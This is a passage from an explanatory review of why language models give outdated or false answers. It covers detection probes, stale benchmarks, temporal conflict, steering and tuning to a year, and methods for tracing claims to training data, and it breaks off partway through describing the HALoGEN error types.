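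The probability a model gives its answer is less helpful for detecting outdated answers. Entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability, averaged 1.12 for correct answers about unchanged facts, 1.99 for answers naming an earlier holder and 2.93 for invented answers. But 31% of the answers naming an earlier holder had lower entropy than the typical correct answer. The model did learn that Tuchel coached Paris Saint-Germain, so it can give his name a high probability.

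Elbadry and colleagues then tested whether such measures could pick out the changed facts. They scored each method by the chance that it ranked a randomly chosen changed fact above a randomly chosen unchanged one. Existing methods, which included entropy, agreement between repeated answers and probes for correctness, averaged 0.49 to 0.57 across the six models. This is not surprising, because the models were often wrong about unchanged facts too. A model's uncertainty may show that it doesn't know who coaches a club, but not whether the club has recently changed its coach. A probe trained directly to recognise changed facts scored 0.83 to 0.95, depending on the model.

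### What such a probe could be reading

A model has no information about changes that happened after its training ended, so the probe must be using something else that correlates with change, possibly the year in the question. A fact is much more likely to have changed if the question is about 2026 than if it is about 2015, and an unrestricted probe can use that. Elbadry and colleagues therefore trained and tested the probe only on questions about years after the cutoff, which removed this easiest clue and lowered the probe's score by 0.07 on average. Other clues remain, because a fact has more time to change by 2026 than by 2024, and football clubs replace their coaches more often than companies change owners.

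The researchers argue that the probes measure each model's knowledge and not a property of the questions. They took facts that changed between two models' cutoffs, asked both models identical questions about them, and applied to each model the probe trained for it. In at least 97.5% of comparisons, the probe for the model with the earlier cutoff gave the higher score.

That conclusion is too strong. The researchers trained each probe on labels that depended on its model's cutoff, so a change in 2023 counted as a change for Llama 2 but not for Qwen2.5. Two probes could therefore learn different rules from the same clues in the questions and disagree about identical questions, even if neither detected what its model knew. Some of these comparisons also used up to 985 questions, more than the fifth of the data held out for testing, so they probably included facts the probes had trained on.

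The researchers' own results suggest one explanation, which is that the probe estimates how likely a fact is to change. When they strengthened a related signal in the models' internal states, the models favoured their original answers less, and the current holder's score usually rose. They interpret the signal as a measure of competition between possible holders. A job that has often changed hands leaves several names in the training text and will probably change hands again. The training text may also mention coming elections or term limits.

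A direct test would compare facts that had changed since the cutoff with facts that had not, using the same question year, the same type of job and a similar history of turnover. If the probe detects only the risk of change, its score should fall to about 0.5. Elbadry and colleagues did not report such a test. An estimate of risk could still help an assistant decide when to search.

### Tests that go stale

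Researchers who measure stale answers need up-to-date reference answers, which are often missing. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) took the questions whose answers can change over time from five widely used benchmarks, including TruthfulQA. They used software to look up the current answers on the web and compared these with the reference answers. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the reference answers to these questions were out of date. The benchmark SelfAware, for example, still gave China as the world's most populous country, although India has overtaken it.

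Benchmarks with outdated reference answers penalise models for correct answers. Models gave up-to-date answers that the benchmark marked wrong on 8% to 24% of time-sensitive questions, depending on the model and the benchmark. The rate was generally highest for GPT-4o mini and one of the newer Qwen models, so the scores can make a newer model look worse than it is. Outdated benchmarks can also reward an older model for an outdated answer.

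The highest figure, 64%, is for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions from 2019. It is doubtful because even random answers would disagree with the originals only about half the time. The software that looked up the current answers was also wrong about 10% of the time in a manual check. The 24% to 37% range for the other four benchmarks is more believable, though lookup errors probably inflate it too.

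### Outdated pages in search results

Search works well as a remedy when it finds a current page. Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. One was the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts had deferred to federal agencies' reading of unclear laws. When the researchers gave models a document with the current answer, the models followed it in 97–100% of trials.

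The models often followed outdated documents as well. The researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly without a document and added one stating the old position. Without an instruction to trust the document, a Llama model then got 30% of these questions wrong and a Qwen model 37%. Telling the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge raised the error rates to 66% and 75%. Being well informed did not prevent this. GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to 74 of the 83 medical questions that it had answered correctly without a document.

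The experiment probably overstates the risk in everyday use. The test documents were short statements of a recommendation with a year attached, and the models received only one at a time, whereas a search usually returns several pages, some of them current. But the conflict also occurs with ordinary text. Each BoolQ question comes with a Wikipedia passage, and many of these passages are now old. Jiang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B agreed with current facts slightly more often than with the old reference answers when it answered without the passages. When it was given the passages, it agreed with the old answers 12 percentage points more often than with current facts.

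Models can repeat outdated advice even when they are given a document's date. For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old document twice, changing only the date on which the question was supposedly asked. The models should have followed the document when the question was dated before the reversal and ignored it when the question was dated afterwards, but the change of date made little difference. When the prompt stated when the old advice had stopped applying, a Qwen model with 72 billion weights switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. The model could evidently compare dates, but it did not infer from a document's age that its advice might be out of date. Few web pages are marked as obsolete, so a search engine would often have to get this information from another page.

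Ranking newer documents higher also reduced the errors, by 5 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate, but wrong dates could push outdated documents to the top.

Assistants that can search still give outdated answers. In the European Broadcasting Union's 2025 study of answers about the news, 20% had major accuracy problems, a category that covers both outdated information and invented details. ChatGPT, for instance, named Francis as the current Pope after he had died. The name could have come from the model's weights or from an old article the search returned.

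## Why do models give an old answer when they have also learned the new one?

Models can give outdated answers even when their training data probably cover the change, as van Adrichem and colleagues found with OLMo 2 base models. The usual explanation is that the older fact appears more often in the corpus because people have had longer to write about it.

### The frequency account

Suppose a country's leader held office from 2014 to 2024, and a corpus contains 50,000 mentions of that person as leader and 10,000 of the successor. A model that matched these frequencies would name the former leader 83% of the time at a temperature of 1, and almost always near a temperature of 0. Asking for the "current" leader may not help much, because articles from 2016 also used that word for the former leader.

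Beginning the question with "As of 2025" changes the odds. Suppose that 1% of the former leader's mentions, but 45% of the successor's, come from text that refers to 2025. The odds of the former leader against the successor are then

(50,000 × 0.01) : (10,000 × 0.45) = 500 : 4,500 = 1 : 9

so the model would name the successor 90% of the time. The date doesn't say who is in office. It makes the model's prediction depend more on text associated with that year, so it can only help if the corpus contains enough text that links the successor to 2025.

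Some evidence suggests that models follow such counts. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often past verbs, and how often present or future verbs, followed phrases like "In 2015 there" in the two stages of OLMo 2's pretraining text. These counts put the text's current year at 2020 in the first stage and 2024 in the second. The year implied by the models' own choice of tense also moved later, from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller model and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger one. However, the study tested grammar, not facts about office-holders.

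In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) searched an open corpus for the titles of Cochrane reviews, which summarise the evidence on medical questions, and found that the titles of older reviews tended to appear more often. They also tested eight models on 512 questions for which a later review had changed the verdict. The models gave the outdated verdict in 32–41% of their answers, but this is weak evidence of outdated knowledge, because there were only three possible verdicts and random guessing would pick the outdated one a third of the time. The title counts are more informative, although they don't show which verdict the surrounding text gave.

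*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) reports that models did better on historical and timeless French trivia than on questions about the 2000s to 2020s, and suggests that encyclopedias and teaching materials repeat older facts more often. The result also fits the frequency account, but recent questions may be harder for other reasons. A better test would compare the old and new answers to the same question.

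### Parametric temporal conflict

*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison for 8,746 changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024. The changes came from Wikidata and covered heads of state, heads of government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. The study left out anyone replaced after less than 180 days, so that the older fact had time to appear in training text.

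They tested four open base models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. For each change, they asked a plain question, such as "Who is the head of state of France?", and the same question beginning with "As of" and a date in the successor's term. They then compared the probabilities each model gave the two names, averaging per token so that long names were not at a disadvantage.

They call it **parametric temporal conflict** when a model has learned both facts but favours the older one by default. In their counts, a record is a conflict if it meets two conditions:

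- P(old name | plain question) > P(new name | plain question)
- P(new name | dated question) > P(old name | dated question)

The second condition alone does not show that the model knows the successor, because one of two unfamiliar names will always be more probable than the other. The researchers therefore also calculated the conflict rate for only the records where the successor's name averaged a probability of at least about 5% per token after the dated question. They treated the newer fact as recoverable in these records.

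| Model | Older name favoured, all records | Newer fact recoverable, all records | Conflict, recoverable records only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 53.0% | 28.2% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.4% | 39.8% | 7.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.0% | 64.6% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.0% | 66.1% | 10.3% |

Llama 3.1 8B favoured the older name in about 4,720 records, but only 596 of these, or one in eight, were conflicts in which the newer fact was recoverable. For the smallest model, it was 101 of about 4,640. So a model can store a newer fact and still favour the older one, but this explains only a small part of the preference for older names in these tests. In the other records, the model may have barely learned the successor's name, or its association with the predecessor may have been too strong for a date to overcome.

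Much of the preference for the older name may also be guesswork. A model that knew neither name would favour the older one about half the time, and many of the records concern obscure clubs and companies. The models favoured the successor in 47.5–50.5% of all records when asked the dated question, only 0.5 to 4.5 percentage points more often than when asked the plain one. In the smallest model, adding the date switched 2.4% of records to the successor, but the overall figures imply that it also switched about 1.9% to the older name. Many of that model's apparent conflicts could therefore be noise.

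The 5% threshold does not remove all the noise, because the later parts of a name are often easy to predict from the first. If a model gives the first token of a four-token name a probability of 0.01% and each of the others 90%, their geometric mean is about 9%, so the name passes although the model would almost never produce it.

The newer name is not always current. One record covers France's change from Nicolas Sarkozy to François Hollande in 2012, so both names are now out of date. The 53–54% therefore does not measure how often models give outdated answers. Hossain and colleagues also caution that their conflict rates do not estimate how common the problem is in real use, because they did not sample users' questions.

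Conflicts were more common for prominent offices. In Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5% of the records about heads of state met the two conditions, compared with 7.3% of all records. Models are more likely to have learned both names for a president than for a football coach, so a date may help more with the questions people usually ask than the overall rates suggest.

### What switches the answer

Hossain and colleagues then tried several ways to get the models to give the newer name in the conflict cases. The table shows how often each one worked.

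| Model | Date before the question | Instruction to be up to date | Copying one layer's state | Steering | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61% | 42% | 72% | 52% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78% | 28% | 85% | 62% | 18% |
| Mistral 7B | 79% | 15% | 82% | 29% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 19% | 82% | 38% | 31% |

The date was a short prefix such as "In 2023:". The researchers had selected these cases because a date switched the answer, so the result mostly shows that the effect usually survives a change of wording. In 19–39% of cases it did not. Telling the model to give the current fact, without naming a year, worked much less often. This fits the frequency account, since text from every period describes its own facts as current.

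The date also helped much less when the models wrote their own answers. In a separate test on held-out conflict cases, they named the successor only 1–15% of the time with the date prefix. Base models often continue such a question without naming anybody, as in "The head of state of Sri Lanka is the President." The 61–81% in the table therefore describes a change in the relative probabilities of two names, not how often the models answer correctly.

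The researchers used activation patching to find where the date has its effect. They copied the model's internal state at the end of the dated question into a run on the plain one. Copying the state of a single layer had almost no effect in roughly the first 60% of the layers, but switched 72–85% of the answers at the best layer. In each model, between 6 and 14 neighbouring layers worked nearly as well, so no single layer is responsible. Patching works better in later layers partly because the last layers already hold much of the prediction for the next token. In Llama 3.1 8B the best layer was the last one, where copying the state comes close to copying the start of the answer.

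To steer the models, they calculated the average change that a date made to the internal state and added it to the state during the plain question. As a control, they added a random change of the same size. The average change worked far better than the random one in the two Qwen models but only slightly better in Mistral (29% against 24%). The random change switched 18–31% of the answers, which suggests that the two names were often already close in probability. In a test on held-out office-holders, steering also altered about 15–21% of the answers to questions without a conflict.

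Steering would be more useful if software could apply it only where needed, but Hossain and colleagues could not reliably detect conflicts. Their probe scored 0.47 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance, on office-holders whose countries, clubs or companies were not in its training data. Steering only the questions it flagged corrected 3–8% of the conflicts. An earlier version of the probe had scored higher, partly because records about the same organisation appeared in both the training and test data.

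The study tested the frequency account only indirectly, by comparing models of different sizes and families, and did not count how often each name appeared in the training text. In the three larger models, conflicts were most common for changes in 2020 and 2021. Llama 3.1 8B, which has a later cutoff, also had many conflicts for changes from 2022 to 2024. This pattern would be expected if conflicts arise mainly while a successor still has few mentions.

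The overlap between models offers less support for this. Mistral and Llama 3.1 8B shared 193 conflicts, while the two Qwen models shared only 38. Hossain and colleagues cautiously take this as a sign that the recency of the training data matters more than a shared design. But the Qwen models also had fewer conflicts in total. Given the number of conflicts in each model, both pairs shared about five times as many as expected by chance, so the comparison doesn't support one explanation over the other. A direct test of the frequency account would count how often an open corpus mentions each office-holder and check whether the ratio predicts which name the model favours.

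### Tuning a model to a year

Developers can also train a model to prefer more recent answers even when the prompt gives no date. Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues call this temporal alignment in *Set the Clock* (2024). They used Wikipedia tables to write 20,148 questions that each had at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023, then scored models against the answers for each year. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how many words an answer shares with the reference.

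The training data of Llama 2 70B run to September 2022, but its answers best matched those for 2019. Zhao and colleagues tried three ways to make it give 2022 answers. First, they prompted it with the year and five example questions with answers from that year. Second, they fine-tuned it on 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers, without mentioning any date. Third, in adaptive tuning, they trained it to give the latest answer it seemed to know for each question, after stating the year of that answer.

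| Llama 2 70B | Score on 2022 answers | Score on the best-matching year for each question |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Prompt with year and examples | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Tuned to 2022 | 27.9 | 55.4 |
| Adaptive tuning | 25.7 | 57.9 |

Tuning raised the score on 2022 answers by 62%, hardly more than the prompt did. Its main advantage over the prompt is that users don't have to add anything to their questions. An assistant built from the same model scored 16.2, so ordinary post-training is not a substitute for this tuning.

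The second column suggests that tuning mainly changed which of its stored answers the model gave. If tuning had taught the model many new facts, the score on the best-matching year would probably have risen, but it stayed almost the same. The test questions also came from different Wikipedia pages than the training questions. The gains were larger on popular subjects, where the model was more likely to have learned the newer answer. When Zhao and colleagues instead trained the model on answers from random years, it generally did not shift towards recent ones.

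Even after tuning, the model scored only about half as high on 2022 answers as on answers from the best-matching year, so it still often gave an answer from the wrong year. Missing knowledge must be part of the cause, because Llama 2's training data do not cover the end of 2022. Tuning to 2019 produced the highest score of any year tested. Tuning to an earlier year also worked, and tuning to 2010 raised the model's score on that year's answers to 2.8 times the original.

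Some of the gains may come from learning the target year instead of recalling facts. Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2025), in *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering*, point out that any reasonable year from this century earns about half the marks on a question about when the latest Awit Awards ceremony was held. Zhao and colleagues had removed 90% of the questions with numerical or very common answers, which limits the problem but does not eliminate it.

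Govindan and colleagues steered Llama 2 instead of tuning it. They recorded the internal state the model produced for a phrase such as "2022" and added it to the state for an undated question. When asked for the current prime minister of Japan, the smallest version had named Yoshihide Suga, who left office in 2021. With steering, it named Fumio Kishida, the correct answer for 2022. The method raised scores by up to 10 points over undated questions and up to 5 points over dated ones. These are the best results among several phrases and layers. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, a plain date worked better than steering.

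*Does Time Have Its Place?* (2025) identified attention heads whose removal made models match facts to the wrong times but left their knowledge of unchanging facts intact. These heads may explain why adding a year to a prompt can change the answer without giving any new information about the subject.

### Choosing a remedy

A model may give an outdated answer because it learned both the old and new facts but produces the old one, or because it never learned the new one. Remedies differ in which of these problems they can fix.

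| Remedy | Newer fact stored but not favoured | Newer fact missing |
|---|---|---|
| Date in the prompt | Often helps | Cannot supply it |
| Tuning to a year | Helps, most on popular subjects | Not designed to supply it |
| Editing the weights | Can replace the old answer | Can add it |
| Retrieval | Helps if the search finds a current page | Supplies it for that answer |

The easiest remedy is to include the date in every prompt, which software can do automatically. But van Adrichem and colleagues found that a date in the prompt can change the year a model states while barely affecting its verb tenses. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested the reverse, telling models to answer as if their knowledge had ended earlier, and found that this only partly worked.

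Tuning builds the preference into the weights, but the preference also goes out of date. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) describes the result as a static model, so developers would have to repeat the tuning. Tuning may also do harm when the model lacks the newer fact, because training a model on answers it doesn't know can encourage it to invent others. Zhao and colleagues therefore chose the 5,000 questions whose 2022 answers the model already came closest to giving.

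Knowledge editing changes selected weights to replace one stored fact with another. It can correct both kinds of stale answer, but somebody must first know which facts have changed. *WikiBigEdit* (2025) shows the scale of that task. It compares successive copies of Wikidata to collect real changes for testing editing methods. It also includes questions whose answers should stay the same, because an edit can disturb facts it was not meant to change.

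When van Adrichem and colleagues edited a small model to change the year it stated, its verb tenses still implied a year between 2020 and 2023. When they edited it to change its tenses instead, it still gave the year as 2022 or 2023. The two edits used different methods, but the result suggests that correcting one expression of a fact may leave others unchanged.

Retrieval leaves the model's weights unchanged, which is how the survey *Bring Your Own Knowledge* (2025) distinguishes it from editing and further training. It is the only one of the four remedies that can keep up with daily news. A model can still give the old answer if the old fact was frequent in its training data. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models with prompts that contradicted a memorised answer. It found that larger models tended to favour the memorised answer, as did models asked about more frequently mentioned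 subjects, although model families varied a lot. The corrections in such experiments are often invented, such as a prompt that says London is the capital of Poland, and a model has good reason to reject them. With real updates, Ahmed and colleagues found that models followed a current document almost every time.

Developers could also address the problem during pretraining, which normally mixes text from all periods. *TiMoE* (2025) instead trains a separate model on each period's text. When a question comes with a date, the system uses only the models trained on text up to that date, so later text would not affect an answer about 2015. Developers can add a model for a new period without retraining the earlier ones. For a question about today, however, the models trained on older periods still contribute, so the system must learn to give the newest model enough weight.

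## How can a false claim be traced to the documents behind it?

Testing the frequency account directly requires access to a model's training text. Attribution, the search for the training documents that a model's output depends on or repeats, requires it too. Many developers publish a model's weights, which let anyone run it, but not its training text. Outsiders can look directly for the source of a false claim only if the model is fully open, meaning that its developers publish both.

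### Open corpora

Much of the research on tracing uses the Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Olmo 3 came out in November 2025 with Dolma 3, a corpus of 9.3 trillion tokens, according to InfoQ (2025). Ai2 selected about 5.9 trillion of those tokens for pretraining. Olmo 3.1 followed in December 2025, and the European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* page links to its training data. Ai2 added the smaller Olmo Hybrid in March 2026.

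Olmo has few fully open alternatives. Willison (2025), in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, mentions Marin, from Stanford, and the Swiss project Apertus. All the fully open models are small compared with the leading commercial ones. Older open corpora such as the Pile, C4 and RedPajama are still useful for experiments.

### Searching the text

The simplest way to trace a claim is to search the corpus for it. WIMBD ("What's In My Big Data?"), a set of tools by Elazar and colleagues, includes an inverted index, which lists the documents containing each word. It can find every document that mentions both "Freud" and "cigar", in any order. The index covers Dolma v1.7, an earlier Ai2 corpus. Other researchers can use it instead of building their own, as *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) does.

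Infini-gram finds exact phrases using a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Because the list is sorted, each step of a search halves the part left to check, so searching trillions of tokens takes only about 40 steps. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) uses a different kind of index to extend exact search to larger collections.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses infini-gram to trace whole answers. For the largest OLMo 2 model, it searches all the training data, including the post-training data, which totals 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

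1. The software finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data. A stretch may not cross the end of a sentence or break a word, and the software drops any stretch that lies inside a longer match.
2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches, one for every 20 tokens of the answer. To find them, it multiplies together the frequencies of each stretch's tokens in the training data and takes the lowest products, which favours long stretches and rare words.
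3. It fetches up to ten documents for each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and snippets that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that rewards shared words, especially rare ones. The user sees the matching stretches highlighted in the answer, with the documents beside it.

The first step needs only one basic look-up for each starting point in the answer, although an answer of 458 tokens, the average in Liu and colleagues' test, contains about 105,000 possible stretches of text. For each starting point, the software takes the text from there to the end of the answer and finds where it would fall in the sorted list. The full text almost certainly isn't in the corpus, but one of the two neighbouring entries in the list shares the longest possible opening with it, and that opening is the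 match. Steps 1 to 3 took 4.46 seconds on average.

Highlighted text may not be a claim. In an example from *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), one of the matches in an answer about the singer Celine Dion is "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began". The documents may also be about a different subject. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge them, and it rated 63% of the top-ranked documents and 55% of the top five as relevant. The researchers warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the answer, or even as evidence for it.

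### Estimating influence

Text search can show that a document contains a claim, but not that training on the document affected the answer. An influence function estimates this effect from the finished model. It estimates how much less probable an answer would become if developers removed one document and trained the model again. For a training document *z* and an answer *z′*, the score is

I(*z*, *z′*) = ∇L(*z′*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

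L is the loss, and ∇L(*z*) is its gradient on the document, or how the loss changes as each weight changes. H, the Hessian, describes how the loss curves, and its inverse turns the document's gradient into an estimate of how the final weights would shift if the document were left out of training. The score is high if training on the document moved the weights in a direction that made the answer more probable.

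The formula assumes that training stopped at a true minimum of the loss. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that neural networks rarely reach one, and that the usual corrections change what the score measures.

It is also impossible to calculate directly for a large model, because with 8 billion weights, H would have 64 billion billion entries. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse and colleagues (2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC, which represents each layer's part of H with much smaller matrices. This let them apply influence functions to language models with at least 810 million weights for the first time. They searched only a small part of the pretraining text, for a small number of answers. They also studied pretrained models, so their scores help explain how an assistant became able to give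 a response, not why it gave that one.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, pretrained a model with 8 billion weights on C4 and searched the whole corpus to trace its answers. They compressed the gradient of each of the corpus's 365 million passages to 65,536 numbers and stored the results, which took up 87 terabytes. To trace a new answer, their method, TrackStar, calculates one gradient for that answer and compares it with the stored ones. It also scales all the gradients to the same length, because long, irrelevant passages would otherwise rank highest.

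### Stating a fact and influencing an answer

Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar against BM25 on about 5,400 facts, such as which country a college is in. They checked how often at least one of the top ten passages stated the fact. To measure each passage's effect, they trained the finished model on it for one more step and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer.

| Text searched | Passages chosen by | Fact stated in the top ten | Average change in probability |
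|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | BM25 | 77.3% | +0.41% |
| Wikipedia sentences | TrackStar | 49.6% | +0.90% |
| Wikipedia sentences | Known to state the fact | Always | +0.52% |
| All of C4 | BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| All of C4 | TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that stated a fact, but TrackStar's passages had over twice the effect on the model. Even sentences known to state the fact had less effect than the passages TrackStar retrieved.

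Many of the influential passages shared only a name or a type of answer with the question. When the model correctly said that Alemayehu Shumye had died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have guessed the city from the Ethiopian first name. For facts with 100 to 1,000 mentions in C4, nearly 40% of the top passages stated the fact, and about another 40% matched at least part of one of the names in it.

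Some of the gap between the documents that state a fact and those found to influence the model probably comes from how researchers measure influence. If a model already knows a fact well, one more training step on a sentence stating it will change the model little, even if such sentences originally taught it the fact.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found a related weakness in influence scores. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, so only their documents could have taught it those facts. When a single document taught each of 50 invented functions, the influence method TRAK found about 90% of the right documents. With 50 documents per function, it found fewer than 10%, and EK-FAC's figure fell from 70% to 45%. Irrelevant documents worded like the test question reduced TRAK's score to almost zero. BM25 did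 well throughout because the functions had distinctive names.

The standard loss is part of the reason gradient-based tracing misses the right documents. A token's gradient contains the factor 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token, so the gradient almost vanishes for text the model has learned well. Averaging over a whole document then hides the few tokens that matter. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens, which raised the share of the right documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

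Some of the unrelated passages that TrackStar ranked highly may therefore be mistakes of the method, but probably not all of them. A model could guess a fact about a real person from their name, nationality and profession, which also appear in thousands of other documents, but no other text could support a guess about an invented function. Chang and colleagues also found that the influential passages stated the fact more often as their models grew.

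This makes it hard to blame a false claim on one source. Chang and colleagues' model wrongly gave English as the language of the French word "Présent". One of the passages that most influenced this answer was a web page that kept repeating a notice that an entry was available only in English and other listed languages. The page contained nothing false, so a fact-checker would have had no reason to remove it. The researchers also looked for passages behind 1,592 answers that they had marked wrong, and found a passage stating the model's answer for 28.5% of them. Many of the answers with such a passage were actually right, such as "actor" for Ricky Gervais, who is both an actor and a comedian.

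### Retraining without the documents

Retraining a model without the suspect documents is still the direct test of whether they caused a claim. Sindlinger and colleagues used this test, training one model on all the text and another on only the text that did not contain a particular fact or grammatical pattern. If the first model prefers the correct sentence to altered versions and the second does not, the first model probably learned the fact or pattern from the removed text. They then checked whether influence functions identified that text. The highest-scoring examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the fact or pattern.

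Retraining a model without certain documents can show that they did not cause a false claim, as well as that they did. Sindlinger and colleagues cite two studies from 2026, by Nadkarni and colleagues and by Cohen and colleagues, in which removing or anonymising mentions of people, places and other entities made models less likely to learn facts about them. But Nadkarni and colleagues also found that passages mentioning both halves of a fact do not fully explain how models learn it. In another study they cite, by Christoph and colleagues, models recalled facts whose two halves had never appeared together in the training text. A model might still make a false claim after every document stating it is removed, because it can guess the claim from other text.

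Researchers also have to remove the suspect documents as a group. Suppose 300 pages repeat a myth about a plant. Removing any one of them would hardly change the model's answer, so an accurate influence function, which estimates the effect of removing a single document, would give every page a score close to zero. Removing all 300 might end the false answers. Researchers therefore need a search good enough to find all the pages before they can run the test.

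Checking influence scores by retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or nearly eight months on a single GPU, in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar. Results also vary between training runs on the same text, so one changed answer may be due to chance.

Using small models makes the test practical but limits the claims it can cover. Sindlinger and colleagues first trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens from Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. Only 601 of their 7,731 test facts involved two names that appeared together more than ten times in that text, so they trained another model on Wikipedia.

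### A false knowledge cutoff

The 13-billion-weight version of OLMo 2 gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, which was wrong. According to HKUST Library's *Look Inside an LLM with OLMoTrace*, Ai2 used OLMoTrace to trace the claim to the model's post-training data. The Decoder's *Everyone can now trace language model outputs back to their training data* specifies that it came from fine-tuning examples. Liu told VentureBeat, in *What's inside the LLM?*, that OLMoTrace had shown some of the post-training data to be bad.

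Ai2's *OLMo 2 32B* (2025) traces the date to the "synthetic data generation process", in which software writes sample conversations. Another model probably wrote some of the samples and mentioned a cutoff that did not apply to OLMo. Before training the version with 32 billion weights, Ai2 removed the instructions that mentioned a cutoff date, and did the same for the preferred answers in another dataset, which teaches a model to choose between responses.

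The match alone would be modest evidence, since many documents mention August 2023. It is more convincing because a model could hardly have learned from web pages written before it existed when its training data would end. The explanation also fits van Adrichem and colleagues' finding that the year an OLMo 2 model gives depends heavily on its post-training data.

Ai2's repair was sensible, but it didn't isolate the effect of removing the cutoff dates, because the newer model was also larger and had different mathematics data. The announcement also gives no figures for how often either model stated the wrong date. A cleaner test would repeat the post-training of the 13-billion-weight model with only the cutoff dates removed. Post-training data made up only about 0.03% of the tokens that OLMoTrace searches for the 32-billion-weight model, so such a test should take far less compute than repeating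 pretraining.

### Where tracing goes wrong

Most false claims are harder to trace than a date in a small dataset. Exact search fails when a model has paraphrased a claim, and it can fail after much smaller changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested whether the original code could still be found after variables and other identifiers were renamed. OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens, but on passages longer than 15 tokens it scored about 30 to 45 points below another method on a measure of how highly each ranked the true source. Each new name broke a long match into short ones, which many unrelated documents also contained.

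Sometimes no document states the claim. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, the question was about a man's native language, and the top passage gave only his birthplace, Amsterdam. Dutch was a good guess, but if he had grown up speaking French, the same inference would have produced a false claim from an accurate document.

A match can also be a coincidence. Willison asked Olmo 3 to write a conference biography of him, and it wrongly said that he had co-founded the AI company Cohere and worked at Anthropic. OlmoTrace highlighted documents that had nothing to do with him. One was a page about somebody else that shared the phrase "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in" with the biography. Failing to find a source does not prove that the model invented these claims, because the training data might have stated them in other words.

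OLMoTrace fetches at most ten documents for each stretch of text, so the number it displays doesn't show how common a claim is. To find the total, a researcher has to count the phrase with infini-gram, then count other wordings separately.

Even with open models, researchers sometimes search the wrong corpus. The study of verbalised confidence that used the WIMBD index lists Dolma v1.7 as OLMo 2's pretraining data, but Ai2 drew that data from several collections, including Dolma. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) counts phrases in the same corpus, but calls the corpus only a proxy and the resulting rates approximate. A phrase missing from Dolma could still have been in OLMo 2's training text.

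Researchers usually can't search a closed model's training data, so they rely on a proxy such as a public crawl. Snoswell and colleagues could only infer that GPT-3 had learned "vegetative electron microscopy" from Common Crawl. In a later OpenAI model, GPT-3.5, completions with the phrase were 2.2 times as likely as the next alternative. This is strong evidence that the model had learned the phrase, but it doesn't show which page the phrase came from. Even if a researcher finds a false claim in a public crawl, the company may have filtered that page out, or the model may have learned the claim from a licensed book that outsiders can't search.

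## How much hallucination comes from bad data rather than from the model?

Ravichander and colleagues made the broadest attempt to answer this question. They collected false claims from 14 models and searched pretraining corpora for the source of some of them. The claims came from about 150,000 answers to their benchmark, HALoGEN, which has 10,923 prompts in nine tasks.

### The nine tasks

For most tasks, software splits an answer into small units, such as the packages a program imports or the statements in a summary, and checks each unit against a reference. The last three tasks in the table have no good answer, so the model should decline or point out the problem. The GPT-4 figures come from a 2024 version of the model.

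| Task | Prompts | GPT-4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code that imports packages | 1,085 | 4% of packages invented |
| Summarising news articles | 1,278 | 3% of statements unsupported |
| Simplifying a text | 1,000 | 5% of statements unsupported |
| Writing biographies | 682 | 13% of statements unsupported |
| Yes-or-no questions with reasons | 1,500 | 86% of claims false |
| Counting questions with lists | 1,014 | 63% of claims false |
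| Finding references for a false claim | 1,780 | Gave references 48% of the time |
| Describing an impossible meeting | 1,500 | Almost never described one |
| Listing more items than exist | 1,084 | Gave a list 39% of the time |

The software's checks are imperfect. In samples, they matched human judgments on 91% of statements from summaries, 92% of statements from simplified texts and 83% of answers about meetings.

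Ravichander and colleagues sort false claims into three types:

- Type A: the pretraining data contained the correct fact.
- Type B: the data contained an incorrect fact, or a fact that the model took out of context.
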